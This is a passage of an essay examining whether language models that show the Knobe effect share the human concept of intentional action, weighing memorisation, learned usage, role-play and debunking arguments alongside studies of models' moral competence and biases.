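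Da Pelo and colleagues then tried to get similar results without Centaur's special training. They gave five other language models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, information about the rewards in the game. When the researchers' measure is converted to probabilities, Centaur typically gave about 60% to the choice a person actually made, and the other models gave 56% to 58%. Guessing would give 50%. When the researchers withheld the outcome of the current round, the two models they checked fell almost to chance.

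The other models came close to Centaur but didn't equal it, and Da Pelo and colleagues warn that they had to estimate the probabilities in a different way. The experiment suggests that a model can predict people fairly well in this game without training on millions of human choices. It doesn't show that two very different processes produce the same answers, because the other models are also language models, built on broadly similar principles. The general objection still holds, because two very different processes could produce the same answers, and training a model to match people's answers rewards it for matching them by any means.

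What the objection proves depends on how alike two systems must be to share a concept. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. The computational level covers what problem a system solves and why, the algorithmic level covers what representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers what it is physically made of. A system can be human-like at one level and not at the others.

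Pettit and Knobe propose that people compare the chairman's attitude with the attitude they would expect of a decent person. It probably doesn't matter whether a brain or a computer chip makes that comparison. If a model made it too, it would share our concept at the algorithmic level, which is the level that matters to those who think having a concept depends on having the right internal representation. For those who think it depends on inferences or on the best interpretation of behaviour, the model mostly has to behave as we do, but in many more cases than the Knobe effect covers.

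Even matching human behaviour requires more than giving the same answer as most people. Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level performance, doing as well as people, from human-like performance, which includes making similar errors, being unsure about similar things and varying as people vary. They asked 117 people to judge questions from nine tests for AI systems. On questions about what is morally permissible, people agreed with the official answer only 72% of the time. People are also divided about the chairman, so GPT-4's unvarying answers about him weren't fully human-like by Ying and colleagues' standard.

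### If emotion drives the human effect

The argument from shared errors also assumes that people's answers about the chairman come from their concept of acting intentionally. If emotion drives those answers, a model without emotions must arrive at them in some other way. The evidence that emotion drives them is mixed. Díaz and colleagues couldn't change people's judgements by making them angry or amused. Of the two studies of patients with damage to a brain area important for emotion, the earlier one found the usual Knobe effect and the later one found no significant effect.

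Even if emotion does play a part, it might only be how people notice that something bad has happened. One person can tell that milk has gone off by the smell and another by the date on the carton, and both have the concept of spoiled milk. Similarly, a model could recognise harm without feeling anything and then apply the same concept we do. The shared bias would still be some evidence of a shared concept, though not of a wholly shared process.

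But if Nadelhoffer and Alicke are right, the wish to blame distorts people's judgements, whether or not emotion causes that wish, and the bias is not part of the concept. A model that had the concept and no wish to blame anyone should usually say that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally. Again using invented numbers, it might show the Knobe effect with probability 0.1, while an imitator would still show it with probability 0.85. If the probability that the model has the concept starts at 0.2, finding the effect would lower it to about 0.03.

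## Does training on human text explain the match away?

Language models learn from human writing, and human writers mostly use "intentionally" the way the people in the park did. A model that shows the Knobe effect may therefore be mimicking what it has read, but "mimicry" is used for several different explanations. The model may have memorised Knobe's stories and the papers about them. It may have learned how people use "intentionally" and extended that use to new cases. Or it may be answering as whatever speaker the prompt suggests. These explanations predict different answers, and only memorisation would explain the effect without the model using a concept of intentional action.

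### Memorised answers

Data contamination occurs when a test's questions appear in a model's training data. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, warn that the model may then reproduce a memorised pattern instead of showing its real abilities. The chairman stories are an obvious candidate for contamination because philosophers have reprinted them, along with the usual answers, since 2003.

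A model that has only memorised an answer should still give it after someone changes the story so that the answer no longer fits. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes this happening with an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash and his son is rushed to hospital, where the surgeon says, "I can't operate, that boy is my son!" The traditional solution is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models kept giving this solution even when the riddle stated that the mother had died, or stressed that the surgeon was a man. The equivalent change to Knobe's story would be to have the vice-president assure the chairman that the programme is harmless. If a model still says that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, it is probably reciting.

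People make similar slips. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although Noah built the Ark. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that one failure of this kind doesn't show that a model cannot reason. It does show that the model wasn't reasoning when it gave that answer.

The results of Almeida and colleagues suggest that memorisation doesn't fully explain the match. They also tested GPT-4 and Gemini Pro on nine stories about deception from a study that had not yet been published, so the models had little chance to memorise the answers. In one story, a doctor hides from a dying woman that her son has died, so that she can die peacefully. The models judged whether each deception was forbidden, permissible or obligatory, and their average verdicts correlated with people's at 0.96 for GPT-4 and 0.82 for Gemini Pro. But the stories were written to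 have fairly clear verdicts, and agreement is easier to reach on clear cases than on an odd one like the chairman's.

Models also fail to reproduce some published findings. A 2022 study found that people rate consent as slightly more valid when the person giving it could have thought the decision through but didn't than when the person did think it through. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 all tended towards the opposite pattern. But one recent paper appears much less often in the training text than Knobe's stories do, so the models could still have memorised the chairman case. Outsiders can seldom check, because developers rarely publish their training data.

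### Learned usage

A model that has learned how people use "intentionally" should show the Knobe effect in new stories. If it had learned only to call anything bad intentional, it would match people's judgment of the chairman but wrongly call Ana's accident intentional. If it also considered what people aim at, what they foresee and which norms they break, it would get both cases right. The more such distinctions it draws correctly, the harder it becomes to say what it lacks, because most of us would say that a speaker who applies a word to new cases the way others do knows what it means.

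Almeida and colleagues' experiment on causes shows the difference between a crude rule and a finer one. Suzy's boss tells her to come to the office at nine and tells Billy to stay away. Both turn up and set off a motion detector that reacts only to more than one person. People agree more strongly that Billy caused the detector to go off when he was told to stay away than when he was allowed to be there. All four models showed the same tendency.

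The researchers then changed the detector so that one person was enough to set it off. In this version, people see Billy as less of a cause if he was forbidden to come, perhaps because they imagine him obeying and realise that Suzy would have set it off anyway. In the answers from GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, being forbidden still made him more of a cause. These two models seem to have learned that rule-breakers are causes without learning when people make an exception. The answers from Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 shifted in the same direction as people's, but the effect was too small to be confident about.

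Memorisation doesn't easily explain why GPT-4 reproduced only half of the human pattern, since the full finding had been in print since 2017. The partial match suggests that the model generalised from human usage but drew coarser distinctions than people do. GPT-4 could have learned to use "intentionally" just as crudely, and the chairman stories would not reveal it.

Some evidence suggests that models form general moral categories. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which researchers could tell from a model's internal state which kind of moral concern a text raised, most easily in the middle layers. Nobody had deliberately taught the models these categories. But the review also calls the representations brittle and biased, and the models may not use them in their answers.

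### Playing a part

*Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022) uses the term "moral mimicry" for a model's ability to reproduce the moral biases of a social group. The paper draws on Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that people's moral views rest on concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. According to the theory, American liberals rely mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives rely on all five more evenly.

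Simmons prompted older GPT models and Meta's OPT-30B to explain, as a liberal or as a conservative, why the actions in 3,000 short scenarios were moral or immoral. Simmons then used three dictionaries of moral words to measure which concerns each explanation appealed to. Four models, five concerns and three dictionaries gave 60 comparisons between "liberal" and "conservative" explanations. The difference went the way the theory predicts in 49 comparisons and was smaller than one percentage point in the other 11.

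The prompt also told the model which verdict to defend, so the experiment shows that a political identity changes the words a model uses to justify a verdict, but not that it changes the verdict. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) comes closer to showing a change in the verdict. It found that models' answers to a standard moral questionnaire were fairly stable by default, but that a prompt could shift them. The shift carried over to a donation task, where models told to put avoiding harm first donated 39% less money than models told to put loyalty first.

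Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, treat everything a chatbot produces as role-play. If a base model is given the start of a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is something such an assistant would say. The model is more like an improvising actor than one with a script, because its character isn't fixed in advance. Many characters remain possible, and each line of the conversation rules some of them out.

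Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. The chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones without having chosen an object. If the user gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers. A human player who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one every time.

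A model that calls the chairman's harm intentional may not have had any settled view of the chairman. If it is playing a part, its answer should change with the part, so that it calls the harm intentional when it speaks as a member of the public and denies that it was intentional when it speaks as the chairman's lawyer. A person could do the same on request, but people also have opinions of their own. Shanahan and colleagues hold that a chatbot has none, because "it is role-play all the way down". *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) treats even the helpful assistant as only the default character. On that view, when Almeida and colleagues addressed a model as an artificial intelligence, they got its portrayal of how an artificial intelligence would answer, rather than its own answer.

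Playing a part can still require a concept. An actor with a script can play a surgeon without knowing any medicine, but an improviser who has to answer the audience's medical questions correctly all evening cannot. Similarly, a model that plays an ordinary English speaker through thousands of new stories has to distinguish the harms such a speaker would call intentional from those the speaker would not. Role play does leave doubt about whether the model uses the concept in its own judgments, just as a historian can work out whom the villagers would have called a witch without believing in witches.

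In *Large Language Models*, his own summary of this work, Shanahan allows that future systems could overcome the present limitations, and that speaking literally of their beliefs would gradually become more legitimate.

### Parrots and look-up tables

Some philosophers and linguists think that no amount of human-like usage would be enough. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define meaning as the relation between words and what speakers use them to communicate. A system trained only to predict text is given only the words, so they conclude that it cannot learn meaning from that training, even in principle. A year later, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, called such systems "stochastic parrots", the name by which many people now know the argument. On this view, the systems string words together according to how probable they are, and readers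 supply the sense they find in the result.

A model that only parrots text has been trained on passages where "intentionally" appears near words for knowledge, harm and blame, but it has never seen anyone smash a vase on purpose or knock one over by accident. When it answers "yes" to the harm story, it is continuing a pattern of words, which we mistake for a judgement about the chairman.

The argument depends on a disputed definition of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill think that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, and on that view text contains a good deal of meaning. Bender and Koller's conclusion is also limited to systems trained only to predict text. The models that clearly show the Knobe effect have had further training, some of it on people's judgements of which answers are better. Those judgements carry information about what readers want and expect from a reply.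 A defender of the argument could answer that a preference is just another label attached to text.

Ned Block's argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) makes no assumption about meaning. Block imagines a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and sends the next line. For an hour, the judge cannot tell it from an intelligent person. Yet the machine has no intelligence, since the programmers did all the thinking. Block concludes that whether something is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

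Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine isn't intelligent, but argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the reason is how it uses language, not its inner workings. It only says what others have told it to say, like a suitor repeating love poetry that a friend whispers to him.

Either way, a real language model cannot handle new stories the way Block's machine does. A 100-word story with ten plausible choices for each word could be written in 10^100 ways, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Gemma-2-9B has about nine billion adjustable numbers, so it must treat a vast number of stories alike, and the important question is which ones. But a table with two entries, "yes" for harm and "no" for help, would be enough for the chairman case, so Block's argument is strongest against the test that researchers have used most.

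### When a causal history debunks

The parrot argument is an inference from how a model was made to what it lacks. Grzankowski and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, examine arguments of this type. Some are meant to show that a mental explanation is unnecessary. For example, if a model reports feeling pain, the many human descriptions of pain in its training text explain the report without any pain in the model. Others are meant to show that the model's history rules out a mental explanation. Bender and colleagues argue this way when they say that a model cannot understand because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener.

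For an argument of the superfluous kind to succeed, Grzankowski and colleagues set two conditions:

- **Competition.** The debunking explanation and the mental one must be rivals, so that accepting one means rejecting the other.
- **Better explanation.** The debunking explanation must be the better of the two.

Two explanations of the same behavior are often compatible. We can explain why somebody reached for a glass by the firing of neurons or by thirst, and few people think the first explanation makes the second unnecessary. Similarly, the fact that a system was trained to predict the next word does not rule out that it can reason. A system that has to complete the sentence "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" may do so by learning some logic, and one that has to predict what people will say about a new story may learn to separate what the agent wanted from what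 the agent merely foresaw.

Memorisation could explain a particular answer without the model having the concept. If GPT-4 recited its answer about the chairman, we can't infer from it how the model would judge anyone else. Learning how people use a concept, however, is one way of acquiring it. If the model is playing a role, its answer may not be its own view, but that is no reason to doubt that it grasps the concept.

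Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the debunking explanation plausibly does compete for reports of conscious experience. Whether the Knobe effect is more like a report of pain or a piece of logic depends on what produces it in people. If Pettit and Knobe are right, a system could learn from text to make the same comparison people make. If Nadelhoffer and Alicke are right, a model could pick up the products of other people's wish to blame just as it picks up descriptions of pain, and the training text would then explain its answers instead of the concept.

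The condition that the debunking explanation be better is also hard to meet. Debunkers usually argue that their explanation is simpler because it doesn't attribute concepts or beliefs to the model. But "it learned from human text" would also have explained GPT-4 saying that neither chairman acted intentionally, since legal and philosophical writing is full of the clinical concept. Because the explanation fits either answer, it doesn't predict which one a model will give. The claim that a model has the human concept does make predictions, for instance that the model will call the violation of an unjust law intentional.

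This defence works less well against a debunker who proposes a specific rule, such as "the model calls bad outcomes intentional". That rule is simpler than a full concept of acting intentionally, and it also makes predictions, including that the model will wrongly call Ana's accident intentional. Grzankowski and colleagues recognise that superficial pattern matching is a separate hypothesis, which a model's training neither implies nor rules out. So they have a good reply to anyone who thinks that training alone settles the matter, but the crude rule remains a serious rival explanation for every model that researchers have tested only on foreseen harms and benefits.

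Anyone who argues that a model's history excludes a concept has a heavier burden, because they have to show that a certain kind of history is necessary for the concept and that the model lacks it. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt both steps in Bender and colleagues' argument. They think a model may well learn to represent what readers have in mind while it is being fitted to their preferences, and that cognitive science is too young for anyone to say with confidence what understanding requires. They defend only undemanding attributions, such as belief in a thin sense, and list moral agency among the things that probably demand much more.

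### Learning the word from other people

Children learn which acts to call intentional from remarks like "Did you do that on purpose?" and "She didn't mean to", and we don't conclude that they are only imitating their parents. If learning a word from other speakers ruled out having the concept, nobody would have it. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that people's performance on reasoning problems also depends heavily on what they have met before and on how the problem is worded, so requiring a model to succeed without any relevant experience would be stricter than what we require of ourselves.

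However, children learn the word while living through the kinds of events it describes, which a language model encounters only in text. Shanahan and colleagues stress that human language grows out of dealing with the world and growing up among others who live in it too. A chatbot acts, but in their view it doesn't act "*for itself*". A small child who wants her tower of bricks to stay up is furious when her brother knocks it down, but less furious when she learns that he tripped. She has also knocked down towers herself, both on purpose and by accident, so she knows the difference from experience.

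How much this matters depends on what the aims and the resentment contribute. They may only be how people learn the distinction. In that case a model could have learned it another way, as a referee can learn from the rule book what a deliberate foul is without ever having played. The chairman stories suit a model particularly well because human readers, who have never met the chairman or been harmed by his programme, also have only the text to go on.

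But people may also feel resentment each time they make the judgement. A model that agreed with them would then be relying on a written record of other people's resentment. Its answers might be right for the kinds of wrong that people often write about but unreliable for new kinds, because nobody has yet expressed resentment of them in writing. The evidence about emotion in people is too mixed for us to know which of these accounts is correct.

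The objection that models lack aims may also weaken as models do more. Shanahan and colleagues concede that once a chatbot can send emails or use other tools, the difference between playing an agent that acts for itself and being one "starts to look a little moot". They were thinking of safety, but a system that carries out tasks also has a practical reason to distinguish a task's purpose from its side effects, even if it can't resent anyone.

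### What the base models add

In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi and colleagues found that base models barely showed the Knobe effect. This counts against the idea that models simply copy the effect from human text, unless the base models could not do the task. Simmons's results make that a real possibility. OPT-30B, a base model, used more "liberal" or "conservative" moral language according to the identity in the prompt, and the OPT models tended to show larger differences than the GPT-3 models, most of which had received some fine-tuning. So a base model can reproduce a human moral pattern when asked for prose, which its training prepared it to write. Raimondi and colleagues instead asked for a number from 0 to 10. The two studies concern different patterns and models, but together they suggest that the rating format at least partly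 explains why the base models barely showed the effect.

Role play could also explain why the base models showed so little of the Knobe effect. Raimondi and colleagues' prompt doesn't indicate who is answering, so a base model might continue it as a thoughtful reader, a bored reader, or a web page where the number has nothing to do with the story. Suppose a share w of its continuations show the human gap of 3.15 points and the rest show none. The average gap is then 3.15 × w. The base version of Gemma-2-9B had a gap of 0.51, which makes w about 16%, and Mistral's 0.06 makes it about 2%. Fine-tuning would then create the effect mainly by making the model answer consistently as one attentive speaker. If so, a prompt that introduced such a speaker should produce much of the effect in a base model without fine-tuning.

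Raimondi and colleagues argue that predicting text teaches a model which words go together but does not push it towards consistent moral judgements. Fine-tuning does, they say, and so it amplifies an asymmetry that was already present but suppressed. They cite the base models' internal states in support. But if the asymmetry were already present, we would expect some trace of it in those states, and the measurements found hardly any.

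The effect may instead come from the people who rated the models' answers. Few of them can have rated stories like the chairman's, but they will have seen many answers about people who do harm. A rater who reads that Bill did not intentionally kill the babies may feel that the model is making excuses and prefer a harsher answer. This is close to Adams and Steadman's account of people's answers. The model would then have learned what raters like to hear about wrongdoers rather than how they use the word "intentionally".

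Raimondi and colleagues note that the effect appeared in all three model families, although their developers fine-tuned them in markedly different ways. One company's raters are therefore unlikely to be responsible, but raters everywhere may dislike excuses. Researchers could check this by testing the same model after it is trained on example answers and again after it is trained on human preferences, which Raimondi and colleagues leave to future work. If the effect appeared only after the second stage, human approval would be its most likely source. That still wouldn't show that the model lacks the concept, because children also learn partly from adults' disapproval that "I didn't mean to" doesn't excuse a harm they foresaw.

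## Does a shared bias count against moral competence?

A system that perfectly predicted how people answer arithmetic questions would get many of them wrong. It would reproduce common errors, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, use this example to argue that predicting people's moral verdicts isn't moral competence either. The same thought leads to an argument that a human-like bias counts against a model:

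1. A morally competent judge responds to morally relevant considerations and not to irrelevant ones.
2. A model with a human-like bias responds to an irrelevant consideration.
3. So the model lacks moral competence, or has less of it than it would without the bias.

This argument from error applies even to a model that shares our concept of acting intentionally rather than only imitating people, provided that the concept leads us to make mistakes.

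### Which considerations are irrelevant

Whether the second premise holds for the Knobe effect depends on the dispute about the effect in people. The premise fails if moral considerations are part of the concept of acting intentionally, and it holds if the clinical concept is right.

Even then, the mistake is limited. The harm to the environment is the most morally important fact in the chairman's story, and a competent judge should consider it when deciding how much to blame him. If the harm also makes the judge more likely to say he caused it intentionally, it counts twice, because people blame a man more for what he did intentionally. The chairman then gets too much blame, but he did deserve some, and failing to notice the harm at all would be a worse mistake.

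Nobody can defend a response to option labels in this way, because no theory of ethics makes it matter whether sparing the old is option "(A)" or option "(B)". *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested for such effects by varying how a story was told and how the model had to answer, while keeping the moral conflict the same. The answer format affected the verdict, and often affected whether the model blamed or excused the narrator. Omission bias is harder to classify, because philosophers disagree about whether it is a mistake.

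### From a failure to a missing capacity

Suppose a student does well in her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance in tests set by other teachers. Her tutor will wonder whether she has memorised the answers. Grzankowski and colleagues call this reasoning the robustness strategy. If a model has a capacity, it should succeed at every type of task for which that capacity is enough. If it fails at one, we should be less confident that it has the capacity, because something else may explain its successes better.

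Grzankowski and colleagues accept this in principle, but point out that the failure may have an equally good explanation that leaves the capacity intact. People often think it more probable that a woman is both a bank clerk and a feminist than that she is a bank clerk, though that can't be true. Psychologists conclude that people use a short cut that misleads them in this kind of case, not that they can't reason about probability.

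Some explanations for models' failures have no close human counterpart. Language models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they process text in chunks of several letters. Millière and Rathkopf call ignoring such explanations "auxiliary oversight". They also describe small networks that had learned a general method for a type of addition but still gave wrong answers, because memorised answers interfered with the method until later training removed them. Similarly, a language model could have a sound grasp of intention, but a separate habit of answering harshly about wrongdoers could override it.

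One might object that a capacity so easily overridden is fragile. Millière and Rathkopf reply that the capacity is real if researchers can separate its mechanism from the one that interferes with it. This is a good defense of the model's competence, but it offers little reassurance to someone who relies on the model's behavior.

These alternative explanations are a problem for the argument from error. The most clearly irrelevant influences, such as labels and the word "no", also look most like trouble with the answer format. Huang found that, despite the yes-no bias, models had fairly stable views once they could answer in their own words. The Knobe effect is harder to attribute to the format, since it appears in both yes-or-no answers and ratings, but it isn't clearly an error.

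The argument would be strongest for an irrelevant influence that has nothing to do with the format. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports such an influence. Adding morally irrelevant material to a prompt could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in scenarios with a fairly obvious answer.

### People have biases too

The same paper cites experiments in which distractions, such as the smell of cinnamon rolls or the level of background noise, also affected people's moral judgements. The order and wording of questions affect them too, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) considers it unsettled whether these effects are larger in models. We don't usually conclude from such effects that people lack moral competence. Most of the French judges called the chairman's harm intentional and his help unintentional, and few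 would say that this makes them unfit to judge. By the same reasoning, a bias of similar kind and strength shouldn't disqualify a model.

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) explains that this is easy to overlook because we tend to compare animals and machines with an inflated picture of human abilities, a habit Buckner calls anthropofabulation. For example, researchers have compared children and chimpanzees in tests where the child sat on a familiar adult's lap while the chimpanzee faced a stranger behind a plastic screen.

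Buckner thinks critics of neural networks are similarly unfair when they complain that nobody can tell why a network made a decision. People's explanations of their own decisions can be unreliable too. In choice blindness experiments, a researcher secretly swaps the option someone chose for a different one. Most people then readily explain why they chose the new option, even though they didn't choose it.

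If moral competence required never letting a bad outcome influence a judgement about intention, as a critic might claim, few people would be competent. But this parity reply only removes an objection; it isn't evidence that a model is competent. We overlook the French judges' bias partly because we know so much else about them, including their training and their years of deciding cases. If we knew only how a person or a model had answered the chairman questions, we would have no grounds for calling them morally competent.

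### Asking more of an adviser

A model that advises millions of people may have to meet a higher standard than any one of them, just as a slight tremor might rule someone out as an eye surgeon without making them a bad driver. Buckner allows that there may be good reasons to demand more of these systems than of people. The UAB article on May's work gives the example of relying on a model to decide who receives an organ transplant.

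A model's bias can spread to the people it advises. In an experiment with 274 people, *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) compared people who had talked with a morally slanted model with a control group. Those whose model favoured moral rules were 0.77 standard deviations more inclined towards rules than the control group, and 0.75 less inclined to judge acts by their consequences. Those whose model favoured good consequences were 0.67 standard deviations more inclined to judge acts by their consequences, but no less attached to rules. The researchers slanted these models deliberately. An accidental bias is usually subtler and would probably influence people less.

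A model also gives everyone much the same answer. In the German survey, 9.5% of those who read the harm story denied that the harm was intentional. If we pick twelve such people at random, the probability that at least one of them holds this minority view is:

1 − 0.905^12 ≈ 0.70

If twelve people ask GPT-4 and adopt its answer instead of judging for themselves, the probability that any of them will disagree is close to zero, because GPT-4 called the harm intentional every time. So a model can do more damage than a typical person even if its bias is no stronger, because relying on it removes the disagreement that might have exposed the bias.

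The parity reply doesn't justify exaggerated biases either. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models matched people in clear cases but were uncertain or showed exaggerated biases in complex ones. The gap between Gemma-2-27B's ratings for harm and help was almost twice the human gap, and the models that Cheung and colleagues tested preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Those models also had a bias towards "no" that people don't share, so the parity reply doesn't apply to it.

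Still, a higher standard tests whether a model is good enough for a particular job, and a judge can be morally competent without being good enough for every job.

### Wrong whatever it answers

If a critic treats a model's agreement with people as inherited error and its disagreement as a sign that it is alien, no result could count in the model's favour.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) shows how differing from humans can count against models. It classified the moral language of 13 models by stages of moral development. The models overwhelmingly used the language of the two highest stages, which appeal to principles rather than to social rules or the fear of punishment. Most people don't reach these stages. Such language might pass for maturity in a person, but the paper takes it as a sign that the models learned a style of talking in training. If the models had talked like most people,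 a critic could have said that they were copying people.

The paper also reports that some models chose actions that didn't fit the justifications they gave, which is a failing whether or not people share it.

Elementary probability shows what is wrong with counting both results against a model. Let C mean that the model is competent and M that its answers match people's. Then:

P(C) = P(C | M) × P(M) + P(C | not M) × P(not M)

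The probability of competence before the test is a weighted average of the probabilities after a match and after a mismatch, so the two results can't both lower it. Suppose it starts at 0.4, and a match and a mismatch are equally likely. If a match would lower it to 0.3, a mismatch must raise it to 0.5. A critic who expects to become more sceptical either way should already be more sceptical before seeing any answers.

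Millière and Rathkopf warn against standards that no non-human system could meet. One example, which they call mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that a model can't really add if its method differs from ours, however well it adds. To avoid such standards, researchers can decide which answers are right before they test the model. For the chairman stories, they could judge answers by ordinary usage, the clinical concept, or the wide sense of "intentionally", in which knowing about the outcome is enough.

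| The model's answers | Ordinary usage | Clinical concept | Wide sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm intentional, help not | Fits | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| Neither intentional | Doesn't fit | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| Both intentional | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| Depends on the option labels | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |

If researchers choose the clinical concept, they must credit a model for saying that neither chairman acted intentionally, even though few people say so. If they choose ordinary usage, they can't later dismiss the Knobe effect as an inherited error. Answers that depend on the labels count against a model by any of these standards.

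Researchers could also judge models by a standard that doesn't refer to people's answers. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, criticise existing tests for focusing on whether models match human judgements. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes examining the structure of a model's judgements before anyone decides which values it should have. One structural requirement is transitivity. If a model judges betrayal worse than lying and lying worse than rudeness, it should judge betrayal worse than rudeness. But a model with consistently terrible values could meet this requirement, and so could two models that disagree about the chairman.

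### One bias in a wider record

One bias is not enough to judge a model morally incompetent without looking at its other moral abilities. Kilov and colleagues tested several of these abilities separately by giving moral problems to six models and to people without philosophical training. Each had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a verdict, and say what else they would need to know. Other people then compared the answers in pairs and judged which was better at each task.

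The first experiment used 12 dilemmas from published collections, and no model did significantly worse than people at any of the five tasks. GPT-4o was best at identifying relevant features, where the statistical results imply that judges would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time.

For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new stories that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details. Three of the six models did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten people at this task in the first experiment, but in the second, judges would prefer its answer to a person's only about 41% of the time.

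The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the models, because the researchers had picked the best human answer to each story. It is also unclear how well the judges could assess the answers. They rated professional philosophers' answers no higher than other people's, which could mean that philosophical training doesn't help with such stories or that the judges didn't recognise when it did.

Zhu and Lazar (2026) are more optimistic in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* Lazar also worked on the earlier study, but this paper reanalyses a different test, MoReBench. Philosophers wrote a checklist of points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover, and leading models' essays covered only about 60% to 75% of them. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write their own checklists. Those by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points.

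They also argue that many of the philosophers' points were too specific. Under MoReBench's own rules, a point should reflect what most good answers would include, but 44% of the points did not. After AI models rewrote those points, the average score for the original essays rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

This is good evidence that the low scores came partly from the checklists, but weaker evidence that models reason well. More general points are easier to satisfy, so the rewriting would probably have raised anyone's score. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, covered 86% of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so writing a checklist evidently doesn't separate strong models from weak ones. A long list can also include the right considerations without showing which should decide the case. No philosophers wrote essays for comparison, so we can't tell whether even the original scores were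 below human level.

The two studies are compatible. MoReBench presents carefully prepared dilemmas, much like those in Kilov and colleagues' first experiment, where models also did well. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that a model could write good checklists and still fail in messier situations. Models seem able to state which kinds of consideration matter in ethics, but at least some from early 2025 had trouble finding them in a cluttered story.

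That trouble is a more serious objection to the models' moral competence than the Knobe effect is. The chairman stories contain almost no irrelevant detail, and a model that calls the harm intentional and the help unintentional has at least responded to the fact that matters most.

### Would removing the bias help?

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that removing a bias from a model does not necessarily make it more competent. Many biases are useful shortcuts in the right circumstances, they argue, and correcting one requires choosing what the model should do instead. Suppose a driverless car is heading for three pedestrians and could turn towards one. A bias towards inaction would keep it on course, but neither option is neutral.

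The Knobe effect illustrates this. The fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B rated harmful side effects 9.92 on average and helpful ones 6.09. A developer could close the gap by lowering the first rating to 6.09 or raising the second to 9.92. Under the clinical concept, both ratings should be close to 0. Any of these three corrections would eliminate the effect, but the resulting models would give different answers about whether either chairman acted intentionally, and probably about how much blame or praise he deserved. A developer who aims only to remove the gap hasn't decided which of these models would be right.

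Dentella and colleagues extend their argument to biases found only in models, including the yes-no bias, but this is less convincing. A model that advises you both to leave your meeting and to stay in it can't guide you. It would give better advice if it settled on either, even before anyone had decided which was right, though consistency alone isn't enough for good judgement.

### Competence and caring

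However current models answer the question about the chairman, they don't meet the more demanding definition of moral competence, which includes concern for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* adds that moral decisions affect the lives of the people who make them but don't affect a language model in this way.

This definition suits a friend or colleague better than a source of judgements. A magistrate who no longer cares about the people in court may still decide their cases correctly, and we might trust the verdicts even if we think less of the magistrate as a person. But concern for others may help a judge notice what matters in an unfamiliar case. If so, a model without that concern would probably make more mistakes.

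*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) defines a model's moral motivation as the extent to which its answers follow the moral principles it states, including in difficult or ambiguous situations. Researchers can test this without knowing whether the model cares about anything. By this definition, the Knobe effect would count against a model that says nobody does something intentionally without wanting it, but then says the indifferent chairman intentionally harmed the environment. It wouldn't count against a model that says knowing about a harm is enough to make it intentional but knowing about a benefit is not, although we could still ask that model to justify the difference.

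If Nadelhoffer and Alicke are right, people make their mistake about the chairman because they want to blame someone who has done harm. The error is then a side effect of caring about right and wrong, which may be one reason we forgive it so easily. A model that learned the same answers from human text would make the same error without the concern that excuses it in us.

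## Which tests could tell a moral concept from an imitation?

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, February 2026), the philosopher Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues propose ways to test models for moral competence. They start from the facsimile problem, the difficulty of telling from a model's answers alone whether they come from moral reasoning or an imitation of it.

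Tests written for people don't solve this problem. UAB notes that psychologists designed them to expose human biases and errors. Language models have also probably read the questions, along with experts' comments on them. Haas and colleagues therefore want new questions that a model can't answer well by guessing what people expect to hear.

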